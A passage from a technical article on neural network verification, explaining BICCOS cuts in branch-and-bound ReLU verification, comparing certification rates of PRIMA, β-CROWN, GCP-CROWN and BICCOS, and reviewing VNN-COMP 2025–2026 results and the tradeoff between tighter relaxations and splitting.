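Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs with x₁ ≤ 0 and x₃ ≤ 0. Then no counterexample can have both ReLUs inactive, which gives the cut

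δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1.

Unlike PRIMA's constraints, this inequality can exclude values that the real network produces. It remains sound because the verifier has already covered the excluded inputs.

However, the cut does not help in its original search tree, because the remaining subproblems have either x₁ ≥ 0 or x₃ ≥ 0 and so already satisfy it. BICCOS therefore tries to strengthen each cut by removing splits that contributed little to the bound and checking whether the proof still works. If x₃ ≤ 0 alone is enough for the proof, the cut becomes δ₃ ≥ 1. The verifier can then treat the third neuron as active in every remaining subproblem without splitting it.

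Cuts with fewer variables exclude more cases, so BICCOS explores subproblems with few splits first. It can also begin with several shallow search trees that split on different neurons. A cut from one tree is valid in all of them and may exclude cases that BICCOS hasn't yet explored in another tree.

Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, which makes this a cleaner ablation than the oval20 results. The table shows the percentage of 200 images certified for each of seven networks, so one image is half a percentage point. The basic version of BICCOS uses only its own cuts, while the full version also uses several trees and mixed-integer cuts where they seem useful. The upper limit on the percentage certified comes from attacks.

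| Network | PRIMA | MN-BaB | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS, basic | BICCOS, full | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 44.5 | – | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 41.5 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 37.5 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
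| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 38.0 | – | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 53.5 | – | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 |

Over all seven networks, β-CROWN leaves 110 images that it can't certify and attacks can't break. GCP-CROWN certifies 33 more images than β-CROWN, basic BICCOS 52 more and full BICCOS 68 more. Searching several trees contributes little to these gains. When Zhou and colleagues added it to basic BICCOS, the count rose on two of ten benchmarks, fell on four and stayed the same on four, although they say it significantly improves performance.

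BICCOS's advantage over mixed-integer cuts is clearest on large networks. On two benchmarks with 200 instances each and networks of 14 to 32 million parameters, BICCOS verified 125 and 140 instances. GCP-CROWN, which uses mixed-integer cuts, verified 119 and 134, and β-CROWN verified 119 and 135.

### Which verifiers lead in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on common benchmarks every year. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150, and speed matters only for meeting the time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026.

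*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN in first place, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. By 2024, the α,β-CROWN team had won four years in a row (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*).

α,β-CROWN uses DeepPoly-style linear bounds with optimised slopes, enforces splits with β-CROWN, and tightens the bounds with cuts from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. On smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer solver with α-CROWN's intermediate bounds. Its team doesn't list PRIMA's neuron groups among its techniques, and neither ERAN nor MN-BaB took part in 2026. The leading verifier therefore goes beyond single-neuron relaxations, but with other constraints than those of kPoly and PRIMA.

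The ranking doesn't show how much the cuts contribute, because the tools also differ in their branching rules, attacks and GPU code. It is also weaker evidence of soundness than the large penalty suggests. The organisers generally don't know the correct answers. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool claiming it supplies a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unpenalised if no tool finds a counterexample.

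### Tighter bounds or more splits

A tighter relaxation saves time only if it reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the time per bound. On ResNet6-A without branching, joint constraints raised the average time from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds, a factor of 33. Each level of a full search tree doubles the number of subproblems, so if that ratio applied to every subproblem, the constraints would have to remove about five levels to break even. Ferrari and colleagues measured a 100- to 1,000-fold reduction in subproblems, which corresponds to roughly seven to ten levels.

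Their ablation also shows what joint constraints can achieve without splitting. On ResNet6-A, they certified 39 images in 13 seconds each, while splitting without joint constraints certified 42 in 247 seconds each. On ResNet6-B, both approaches certified 61, but the joint constraints took about a twentieth of the time. So with a short time limit, it can be better to tighten the bounds before splitting.

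In the seven-network comparison, β-CROWN uses splitting and certifies more images than PRIMA on every network, although it relaxes each ReLU separately. It also certifies more images than MN-BaB on all four networks with results for both, even though MN-BaB had 600 seconds per image and β-CROWN had 200. Joint constraints evidently don't make up for a less efficient search, but differences in software prevent a direct comparison of the two relaxations.

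Network size also affects the balance. On small networks, exact encodings can beat both approaches. Ferrari and colleagues combined PRIMA with a partial mixed-integer encoding and, on the MNIST ConvSmall network, certified every image that attacks couldn't break. Each of the three branch-and-bound verifiers they compared left some of these images undecided. On large networks with many unstable ReLUs, a single split changes little, so tighter bounds should help more. But constraints are also harder to compute on large networks, as shown by the failure of mixed-integer cuts on the largest ones.

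In the direct ablations, adding constraints to a verifier that already splits usually lets it certify more images. Generating these constraints, or cuts, competes with splitting for computing time. GCP-CROWN reduces this competition by generating cuts on the CPU while the GPU handles the splits, and BICCOS gets its cuts from the branch-and-bound search.
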